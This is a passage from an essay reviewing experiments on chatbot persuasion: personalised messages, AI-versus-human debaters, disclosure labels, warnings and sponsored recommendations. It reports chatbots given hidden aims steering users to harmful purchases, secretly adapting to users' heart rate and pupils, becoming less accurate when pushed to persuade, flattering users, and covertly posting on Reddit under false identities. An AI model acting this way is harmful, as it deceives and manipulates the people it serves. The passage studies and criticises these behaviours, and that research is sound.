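Researchers have proposed partial remedies. Alberts and colleagues suggest storing only the sensitive details that a user would expect the chatbot to remember, or that would do most harm if it forgot them. For research, Mitchell and colleagues mention projects in which people donate anonymised chats. They also recommend techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. These methods let researchers study an operator's general conduct without reading everyone's conversations, but they are less useful for noticing that a particular user is in trouble. Companies also hold most of the long-run data, so outsiders often cannot check how the companies treat users.

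People change through all their relationships. A new friend may give someone a love of hill walking or a different view of politics, and nobody demands that the friend justify it. Kanwal and Tran agree that such influence is natural, which is why they want to govern it rather than prevent it. But friends can be influenced in return, get tired, have other things to do, and rarely earn money from changing someone's mind. A chatbot is always available, and its operator may profit from changing users and be able to change millions of them in the same way. These differences justify stricter limits on the operator, but not a rule that users must stay as they were.

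### The sleep course over four weeks

For three weeks, the chatbot appeared to be advising the woman who bought the sleep course. In the fourth week, it sold her the course, and nobody told her that its role had changed. On this view, the earlier good advice does not excuse the sale, because it gave her a reason to trust the offer.

The version corrected to meet the design rules would be much better, but under this view, what happens next also matters. If she says no, the chatbot might repeat the offer after every bad night. She could easily refuse one honest offer, but she may accept the tenth because she is worn down. In the course's favour, its weekly group could bring a lonely person into contact with other people.

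To make the arrangement acceptable, the operator would have to say at the start, and again with each offer, that it sells courses. It should ask whether she wants offers at all, stop if she says no, and keep what she confides out of its sales messages unless she agrees. It should also find out after several months whether users are sleeping better and whether they are seeing less of other people.

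## Does tailoring to the individual make a chatbot more persuasive?

Much of the worry about the sleep course is based on the assumption that knowing the buyer made the course easier for the chatbot to sell. Researchers have tested that assumption by giving some people a message tailored to them and others a generic one. One early test used email, a decade before chatbots like ChatGPT.

### Persuasion profiles before chatbots

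Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, worked with a company that sold an activity monitor. Users had to plug the device into a computer to upload their data, and they got no feedback or coaching until they did. The company emailed a reminder to anyone who had not uploaded for three days, and another after six.

The researchers added a short appeal to these emails. One version cited experts ("Experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads of your activity data"), another said that thousands of people were taking part, and a third urged users not to miss out. Kaptein had found in earlier work that an appeal to authority helps on average but can backfire with up to 35% of people, so the message that works best on average might be wrong for many users.

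The software kept a persuasion profile for each user, with an estimate of how often each appeal would succeed. Each estimate started at a prior success rate, μ, which was given the same weight as M past reminders. After *n* reminders using the appeal, of which *k* succeeded, the new estimate was (*k* + *M*μ)/(*n* + *M*).

Suppose the appeal to authority starts with μ = 0.5 and *M* = 4, equivalent to two successes in four earlier attempts. The user then ignores three reminders that use it. Its estimated success rate falls to (0 + 2)/(3 + 4), or about 0.29. Her own record alone would give an estimate of zero, but the formula keeps it higher because three failures could be bad luck. If the next such reminder works, the estimate rises to 3/8, or about 0.38.

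Always sending the appeal with the highest estimate could make an early mistake permanent. So the software drew a random success rate for each appeal from the range consistent with the evidence, and sent the appeal with the highest draw. In the example, the appeal to authority, despite its three failures, would beat an appeal still at its starting estimate of 0.5 in about 23% of draws. As the evidence grows, the ranges narrow and the software settles on what works for that user.

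### Six months of reminders

The trial ran for the first half of 2011. Kaptein and van Halteren randomly assigned new users to four groups and analysed the 1,129 who received at least three reminders. A reminder counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

| Group | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Appeal to authority, the favourite in a pretest | 24.2% | 26.0% |
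| Appeal chosen at random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Appeal chosen from the user's profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder did best on raw success. Fewer people dropped out of the profile group, but the differences in dropout could easily be due to chance.

All the reminders tended to work less well with repetition, and the case for profiles rests on how quickly this happened. In the researchers' statistical model, each further reminder cut the odds of success by about 5% in the plain group but only about 1.5% in the profile group. That difference was too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between choosing reminders by profile and choosing them at random was not, so people may just tire less quickly of reminders that vary. The evidence for profiles is modest, because the model also assumed the same starting point for all four groups and the raw averages point the other way.

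A study of one message could not have found the slower decline, because a decline can only appear over a series. When the first reminder goes out, the profile contains only the starting guesses, which are the same for everyone. The software has nothing to learn from until the user responds or fails to respond.

A chatbot's operator could build a profile in the same way, or by asking the user questions. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues, 2015) describes profiles based on questionnaires as well as on behaviour. The operator would find it harder to tell what had worked, though. If a digital coach tells someone to run for 30 minutes and 14 hours later she runs for 20, she may have followed the advice or had other reasons to go out. Changes of belief are even harder to observe.

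These profiles also raise an ethical problem, because a record of how to persuade someone can be used for any purpose. An operator could learn from exercise reminders that a man follows expert advice, and then use an expert to sell him insurance.

### Messages written for a type of person

Kaptein and van Halteren's team wrote a handful of appeals by hand, but a language model can write a new one for each reader. Matz, Teeny and colleagues tried this in seven small studies with 1,788 people in total (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024). For one study, they asked GPT-3 to "write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone reserved and quiet. Participants compared the two ads and filled in a personality questionnaire.

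Matz and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the ad written for their own personality type. In a repeat with 471 participants, someone one standard deviation (SD) more extraverted than average favoured the extravert's ad by 0.29 SD. The effects were smaller for openness and conscientiousness, and the researchers found none for agreeableness. Other studies in the set covered trainers, exercise and climate policy. The researchers concluded that personalised messages were more influential than non-personalised ones.

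The iPhone studies have two limitations. Participants said which ad they found more effective, but the studies didn't measure whether the ads changed their minds or led them to buy a phone. The studies also compared each matched ad with one for the opposite personality. Introverts may have preferred an ad about quiet evenings only because they disliked the one about parties, and a good ad for everybody might have done better than both. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also relied on ratings. In its first study, people found real political ads from Facebook more persuasive when the ads matched their openness to new experience.

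*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) used a tougher comparison. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues, such as support for NATO. Some participants read a message tailored to as many as nine facts about them, including their age and political party. Others read a strong generic message or one tailored to the wrong facts. A control group read no message.

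Averaged over the four issues, the generic message moved opinions by 6.20 points out of 100, correctly tailored messages by 4.83, and wrongly tailored messages by 3.12. The gap between generic and tailored messages could be due to chance, although the generic message did clearly better on NATO and on sanctions against China. Using more facts about the reader made no reliable difference.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggested three reasons why tailoring did not make GPT-4's messages more persuasive. The best argument on an issue may depend little on who is listening. GPT-4 may also have had a poor idea of what particular groups believe. Or it may have known the typical view of, say, Democrats and written for a stereotype that put real Democrats off.

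Teeny and Matz, two researchers from the advertising studies, warned against reading too much into this result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that it did not show tailoring to be useless. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they expected later work to find some advantage.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested whether tailored appeals raise more in real donations than generic ones. They did in the second of its two studies but not in the first, and appeals tailored to the wrong person did worst in both. The researchers suspect that tailoring worked better in the second study because the human writers addressed their own demographic group, which is easier than addressing several.

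### Tailoring inside a conversation

Tailoring might matter more in a dialogue than in a single message, because a chatbot has several chances to use what it knows about the user. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* raised this possibility in 2025, and two sets of experiments are relevant to it.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms online for ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, one debater received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. When that debater was GPT-4, the researchers told it to use these facts to make its case more convincing.

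With the personal facts, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of bringing its opponent closer to its side than a human debater without them. This comparison changes both the debater and access to the facts, so on its own it can't show that tailoring works, although news reports and later papers often cite it as proof. GPT-4 without the facts had 21.9% higher odds than people, though that difference could be chance.

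Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The 2025 paper reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reports a calculation error. The estimated advantage is 48.7%, with a margin of error from a loss of 2.9% to a gain of 127.6%, so tailoring may have helped a great deal in these debates or not at all. The model is also old. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), dates the model to June 2023 and the debates to the winter of 2023–24.

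*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger project of three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried tailoring them in three ways: putting the person's opinion and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with personal data, and using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

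Taken together, these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none added more than one point in any experiment. With so many participants, the researchers could be confident that the gain was real, but it was tiny. If opinions had an SD of about 27 points, as in the study used earlier to explain the measure, the gain would be 0.016 SD.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, on controversial issues in the United States, neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British results were similar for customising but not for interaction, since a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model.

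Even a "generic" chatbot, which has no profile of the user, responds to what the user writes. If a man says he opposes a new railway because of the cost, the chatbot will talk about cost. So these experiments measured what a profile adds to a conversation that is already partly tailored.

### Facts persuade, and accuracy falls

Other changes in the same experiments had much larger effects. Telling the chatbot to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values produced a smaller shift than telling it only to be persuasive. In some of the models, training for persuasiveness added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3.

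Most of these differences tracked the number of checkable claims the chatbot made. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. By that estimate, all the researchers' tailoring combined had about the same effect as one or two extra claims.

Many of the extra claims were false. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the average effect to 15.9 points, and that 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

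In one test, a model told to make up information made more false claims but persuaded people no better, so lies don't necessarily persuade better than the truth. A likelier explanation for inaccuracy in persuasive chatbots is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of good ones. This fits the earlier finding that chatbots could still talk people out of conspiracy theories when told to use only accurate arguments.

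### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

For a while, language models seemed to persuade about as well as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of only 0.02 SD between the two. The models ranged from versions of GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only one of the 12 comparisons involved tailoring.

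Newer models have been more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British policy, in points out of 100.

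| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching helped them a little at most.

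In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Those who talked with the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

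Listeners' sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was false. Five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by people was too small to detect.

These experiments did not compare a tailored AI with a generic one, so they don't measure what a profile would have added. They do show that an AI without a profile can be more persuasive than experts. Human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they relied more on stories, questions or the listener's values than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts were already failing to persuade.

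Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why the number of claims matters. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or more claims might make a listener more likely to hear one that appeals to her. If the last explanation is right, making many claims substitutes for tailoring, because a chatbot that gives a homeowner ten reasons to insulate her house doesn't need to know which ones she cares about.

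### The chatbot's manner and the user's pulse

A chatbot's manner may win people's trust without having much immediate effect on their decisions. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two experiments by Genç and colleagues in which chatbots asked people to give to charity. The first, published in 2025, varied how emotional the chatbot's language was, and the second, from 2026, varied the personality that its language expressed. Both changed how much trust or empathy people felt, but neither consistently changed what they gave. However, these experiments did not match the chatbot to each user.

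Wei and colleagues' own experiment, from November 2026, tailored a chatbot's arguments to signals that users did not know they were revealing. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes each, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size after each turn, with instructions to infer their state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through.

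While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot with access to their signals as more persuasive than the one without it, by 3.75 to 2.33 on a seven-point scale. Across all four conversations, people's opinions shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's view with sensing than without it, also on a seven-point scale. People moved towards its view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

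These are large effects, but the experiment was very small and each condition covered different topics. More fundamentally, the model without sensing lost both the signals and the instruction to infer a state and choose a tone. The model also asked fewer questions when it had the signals. The instruction may have made the chatbot more assertive, and people may have found that convincing. To test this, researchers could give the model the same instruction with somebody else's heartbeat. If the effect persisted, it would not depend on the user's own signals.

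Even a user who decides not to mention that she is anxious can't easily control how wide her pupils are. If later studies confirm the effect, an operator could adapt a chatbot's wording to such reactions, which she never chose to share and may not have noticed.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave different answers partly because they asked different questions.

| Study | Fitted to | Compared with | Format | Result |
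|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and van Halteren | Responses to earlier appeals | Plain reminder | Series of emails | Lower raw success, slower decline |
| Matz and colleagues, iPhone ads | Personality | Ad for the opposite type | Single ad | Preference for the match on three traits of four |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine personal facts | Strong generic message | Single message | No gain |
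| Salvi and colleagues | Six personal facts | GPT-4 without them | Ten-minute debate | Uncertain, after correction |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions, reasons and personal facts | Chatbots without them | Conversation | Gain of 0.43 points |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Chatbot without signals or the instruction to adapt | Spoken conversation | Large gain in a very small study |

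Tailoring can appear to help or hurt depending on what it is compared with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's test, correctly tailored messages did 1.7 points better than wrongly tailored ones but 1.4 points worse than the generic message. Either difference could be due to chance.

Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same argument and the chatbot can predict who will respond to which one. Suppose half of an audience moves ten points after hearing an argument about cost and six after hearing one about fairness, and the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument, whichever it is, moves opinion by eight points on average. Perfect matching would raise the average to ten. If the chatbot picks the better argument for 60% of people, the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6, or 8.4. If it does so for 40%, the average is 7.6, which is lower than if everyone had received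 the same argument.

A gain of 0.4 points could therefore mean that people respond in much the same way to most political arguments, as Hackenburg and colleagues believe, in which case better data will never help much. But people may instead differ a good deal, and the chatbots may have guessed badly what would persuade each person. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation, or learns from each response as the email software did, might then gain far more from tailoring than one with a few survey answers.

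The evidence so far favours the first explanation for politics, because the British experiments gave the chatbots people's own reasons for their views and this still made little difference. The question is more open for products and habits, because people's reasons for exercising or buying a phone may vary more than their reactions to an argument about NATO.

### What follows if tailoring adds little power

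If a profile adds half a point to the persuasive effect of a political conversation, critics are wrong to treat it as the main source of a chatbot's influence. A law banning profiles would leave almost all of the measured effect in place. The larger danger is a chatbot that gives everyone the same rapid stream of claims, some of them false, when users can't tell which.

Given these experiments, any company that trains or instructs a chatbot to be more persuasive can predict that the chatbot may become less accurate. Under the design rule about predictable consequences, the company should measure accuracy before and after the change, and accept a less persuasive chatbot if that is necessary to keep it accurate.

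The results are a problem for the view that influence must work through a person's own reasoning, because a chatbot can persuade with facts, as that view seems to recommend, and still give people too many to check. Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. If people are persuaded because the list is long, they are using a shortcut, and the facts serve mainly to impress them. A chatbot that gave its three best reasons, with sources, and then waited would respect the user's judgement more, though it would probably persuade fewer people.

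Tailoring can be harmful even if its average effect is small. If it moved one person in 50 by 20 points and nobody else, the average would be 0.4 points. The large experiments tested ordinary survey participants on public policy, so their averages are least informative about the targeting that worries people most, such as finding the hour when a lonely person is most likely to buy something. Few ethics committees would let researchers test that.

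The small effect also weakens the operator's excuse for using personal information. If a tailored sales message works barely better than a generic one, the operator loses little by leaving out what a user has told it in confidence. Even a health service that wants to encourage vaccination would need a better reason than half a point of extra persuasion to build profiles of its patients. These experiments measured agreement, not comprehension, so this objection doesn't apply to tailoring that helps people understand.

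The operator might have sold just as many places on the sleep course by telling users how many people finish it and how much longer they sleep afterwards. The woman could have compared those figures with the free guides, whereas a reminder that she was lonely gave her nothing to compare.

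## Does disclosure protect people?

The woman who bought the sleep course did not know that the chatbot's operator was selling it. Disclosing such facts, as the 1999 design principles required, protects users only if they use the information, and in experiments they often don't.

A chatbot or its operator could disclose four different things.

| Disclosure | How it might read in the sleep course chat | State of the evidence |
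|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "You are talking to an AI." | Several experiments, mostly finding no protection |
| It aims to persuade | "My instructions are to recommend a course." | Several experiments, some finding large effects |
| What it knows about the user | "I mention the group because you said you were lonely." | Hardly tested |
| Who pays for it | "The company that runs me sells this course." | Few experiments, with little effect so far |

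### What people notice for themselves

Disclosure would matter less if people could spot a hidden aim on their own. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people. Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and a cheap one that required a subscription.

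Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The assistant was GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral instructions were to help the participant. The second set gave the assistant a hidden aim of earning points, with 100 for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third added a list of manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. All three sets included the participant's personality scores.

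| Assistant | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems | Mentioned signs of influence, purchases | Mentioned signs of influence, emotional problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.8% |

A harmful shift is a move from the good option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. The list of tactics made almost no difference to these shifts, so an operator needs no expertise in manipulation to cause them. In every group, at least three-quarters of people called their assistant helpful.

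Sabour and colleagues relied on open comments to measure how many people noticed an ulterior motive. They never asked about one directly, so some people may have suspected it without saying so. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money. Still, a hidden aim roughly doubled harmful shifts in people's choices about purchases and tripled them in choices about emotional problems, and few people mentioned it.

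### Telling people that the speaker is an AI

EU law has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested a prominent label of this kind. A chatbot argued for one of 60 policies in chats with 1,500 British adults. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label, and by 13.1 points among people who saw the label, which appeared on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout.

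The label failed mainly because it gave participants no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants knew they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

Other experiments changed what people believed about the source of a message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), people read policy messages with different labels. Almost 95% of those who saw an AI or human label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how persuasive the messages were. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a language model, which was presented to some as an AI tool and to others as a human expert. The conversations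 reduced belief in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

An AI label might even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and the rest believed they were talking to another participant. People argued less with the supposed chatbot and moved further towards its position. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, or doubted that it could hold an opinion at all. Participants apparently resisted less because they saw little point in trying to change the chatbot's mind.

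These results need not conflict. Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with a supposed expert, whereas Tomaino compared it with an ordinary stranger. People may readily contradict a stranger about exercise but defer to an expert about history, in which case only Tomaino's comparison would show a difference. This is a guess, because the studies also covered different topics.

Earlier research was also mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. In another, people thought less of an adviser they knew to be an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. People's opinion of a source can therefore differ from how much it influences them.

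The label is still useful, because people need to know they are talking to a machine to decide what to tell it. Someone may not want to tell a machine about her marriage, for example. Most of these experiments required participants to have the conversation, so they could not measure how many people would have declined.

### Telling people that it aims to persuade

In a third group of the British experiment, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. This disclosure cut the shift in opinion roughly in half, to 6.3 points. Members of this group argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they did not resist by leaving early.

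All three groups had already heard that the chat came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the card only added detail about an aim they could have guessed. It may have worked because it revealed the method or the secrecy, but we cannot tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

A much vaguer warning can work about as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some participants read a short paragraph before talking to a chatbot. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side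 the chatbot would take added no significant protection.

The result matters because an operator with something to hide will not disclose it, but a school, a library or a browser maker could give people the general warning without the operator's help. The warning also did not significantly lower people's trust in AI, so they did not simply reject the technology.

The wording of a disclosure seems to matter, though. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic claim that they believed but most economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Reading beforehand that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts made no detectable difference. Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw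 a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT's persuasive effect on this group was 28% smaller than on people who read nothing beforehand. The group also wrote more and argued back more.

People may respond more strongly to a motive than to a risk of error. Orchinik and Rand's effective paragraph mentioned manipulation, while the ineffective one described a fault that engineers were trying to fix. The subjects also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

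### When a warning protects people from the truth

DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their chatbot to remain truthful, and it argued for the view most economists hold. Of the people who read no warning, 34.4% gave up their misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest partisan warning. If the economists are right, the warning left people worse informed.

The warning was also tailored persuasion. Republicans saw a genuine photograph of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, and Democrats saw a genuine one of him with Donald Trump. The researchers had selected true facts to make each reader distrust the same chatbot, which is much like the selective emphasis that worries critics of chatbots.

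To protect people, a disclosure should make them resist bad arguments more than good ones, so a fall in persuasion alone does not show that it works. To test this, researchers would have to give the same warning before conversations with an honest chatbot and with a misleading one. Orchinik and Rand did not do this, but they call for work on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general.

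In *Just the Facts*, the experiment on conspiracy theories described earlier, the AI changed people's minds even when they knew in advance that it would try. This gives some reason for hope, because a warning may reduce the effect of strong evidence less than that of a one-sided case for a policy. But these experiments used different warnings as well as different subjects, so the warnings could also explain the difference.

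General knowledge about AI does not guarantee caution. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of 407 people, those who rated their own AI literacy highly trusted the AI's competence less but relied on it more. Frequent use might explain both, since regular users see more of the AI's mistakes but also get used to asking it.

### Warnings during the conversation

Some researchers have kept a warning on the screen so users do not have to remember it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. Another added that this can harm relationships and wellbeing.

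Both banners reduced people's trust in the chatbot by between 0.1 and 0.2 SD. Neither reliably changed how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People may enjoy hearing that they behaved well even if they doubt the source. Those who saw the banners also felt just as understood and cared for, and those feelings may be how the flattery works.

A warning about a particular message may protect people better than a general disclosure. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool in which a cartoon dog barks when a second model detects manipulation, such as flattery or a push towards a brand. The dog then asks the user a question about the exchange. The researchers tested it with 150 people, who planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them.

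People who received no help followed the steered advice 71.7% of the time, while those who saw warnings they could dismiss followed it 53.7% of the time. For example, half of the first group chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings, compared with 13% of the second. People who had to type a reply to the dog before continuing followed the advice 63.0% of the time, which may differ from the other two rates only by chance. People who were briefed before the tasks followed it about 60% of the time, which was also not a clear improvement over no help.

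Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although each message had a button for doing so. The dog seems to have changed people's choices without making them better at identifying manipulation. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only 30 people. The tool also raised about four false alarms in 28 messages, which users might not tolerate for long.

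The operator of the sleep course would gain nothing by installing such a dog. An independent tool could help, but it would have to read the user's conversations, including anything she had confided. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model with downloadable weights partly so that it might eventually run on the user's own computer.

### Telling people what the chatbot knows

Researchers have rarely tested what happens when a chatbot reveals what it knows about a user and how it uses that knowledge. Halfway through their study, Wei and colleagues told participants that their heart rate and pupils had been secretly monitored. Because they told everyone at the same point, practice or tiredness could explain any later change.

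A University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, made public in 2025, is the best-known case of chatbots trying to persuade people without telling them. For some comments, the researchers used one model to infer a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and another to fit its argument to those traits.

The researchers acted without consent and also broke the forum's rule that members must disclose the use of AI. Other people were taking part on the understanding that this rule would be followed. The false identities made this worse, because a reader might soften her reply to someone she believed had survived sexual assault.

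A separate objection is that people have not consented to being profiled. A woman might mention her home town in one discussion and her divorce in another. Both posts are public, but she has not agreed to let a chatbot combine them to work out how to change her mind. She would not learn that it had done so from a label reading "written by AI".

According to 404 Media, the university warned the lead researcher and said its ethics committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Reddit announced legal demands against the team.

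The researchers could have asked for volunteers who agreed that some replies over the next few months would come from an AI that had read their old posts. The volunteers would not have known which replies, so the test could still have worked. They might have been more suspicious than usual, which would have made the results less applicable to ordinary users. That is a real drawback, but it does not justify experimenting on people without giving them a chance to refuse.

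### Telling people who pays

In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some titles and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each one. Of this group, 55.5% still chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% of people who saw neither the warning nor the labels. The gap could be due to chance, but a true reduction of around 12 points would also fit the data. The researchers recruited the two groups a few weeks apart, which slightly weakens the comparison.

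Afterwards, participants could swap their book for a dollar. When the researchers explained the whole experiment and offered the swap again, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, whether or not people had seen the labels. The labelled group evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

The labels showed which books had a sponsor, but not that the chatbot gave the other books flat descriptions and added warnings about them. These two behaviors were the most strongly linked to people choosing a promoted book. Occasionally, a model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

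*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that people often miss advertisements woven into a chatbot's answer. It reports that the major commercial services have so far labelled their advertisements and kept them visibly apart from the answer. This makes the advertisements easier to recognise. It also makes disclosure easier to check, because an inspector need not work out which sentences the sponsor influenced.

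Users can sometimes protect themselves by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites tests in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their instructions nudged them to. It reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in 12 models. A table puts the options side by side, which makes it harder for a model to neglect one. These were tests of models, so they do not show how many people would think to ask for a table.

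Saying "we sell this" about the sleep course would be honest, but it might not change much unless the chatbot also mentioned the free guides and seeing a doctor.

### Does disclosure still work after weeks of use?

No study has tested whether disclosure protects people over time. Every experiment on labels and warnings described above measured their effect within a single sitting, and the eight-week experiment on basic income did not test disclosure because it kept its chatbot's aim secret.

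The protection may fade over time. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people responded less to warnings they had seen repeatedly, although changing a warning's appearance slowed the decline. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* raises the same possibility about its own disclosure. People who knew a chatbot's aim resisted partly by arguing back, which takes effort, and few users will keep that up every day. After many useful conversations, users may also decide that the warning was wrong.

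Repeated disclosures could teach people to recognise a sales pitch. A user who sees "we sell this" beside three offers might recognise the fourth without a label. But she might also become so suspicious that she ignores good advice about her health.

Researchers could test whether disclosure protects people by randomly assigning new users of a chatbot to see a disclosure once at sign-up, at the start of every conversation, only beside a commercial suggestion, or never. Users would first consent to using a chatbot that might sometimes steer them on minor purchases. The researchers would then compare how often each group followed steered advice and sound advice in the first week and in the eighth. Without such a study, an operator that discloses its interest at sign-up has no evidence that the disclosure still protects a user who gets an offer a month later.

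## Do repeated conversations change opinions more than one does?

Most of the experiments above measured the effect of one conversation, but people often use the same chatbot for months. Repetition might make a chatbot more persuasive if small shifts in opinion add up, or less persuasive if people tire of its message, as they did of the activity monitor's email reminders. In the most realistic test so far, eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot changed opinions far less than one openly persuasive conversation did.

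### Eight weeks of covert argument

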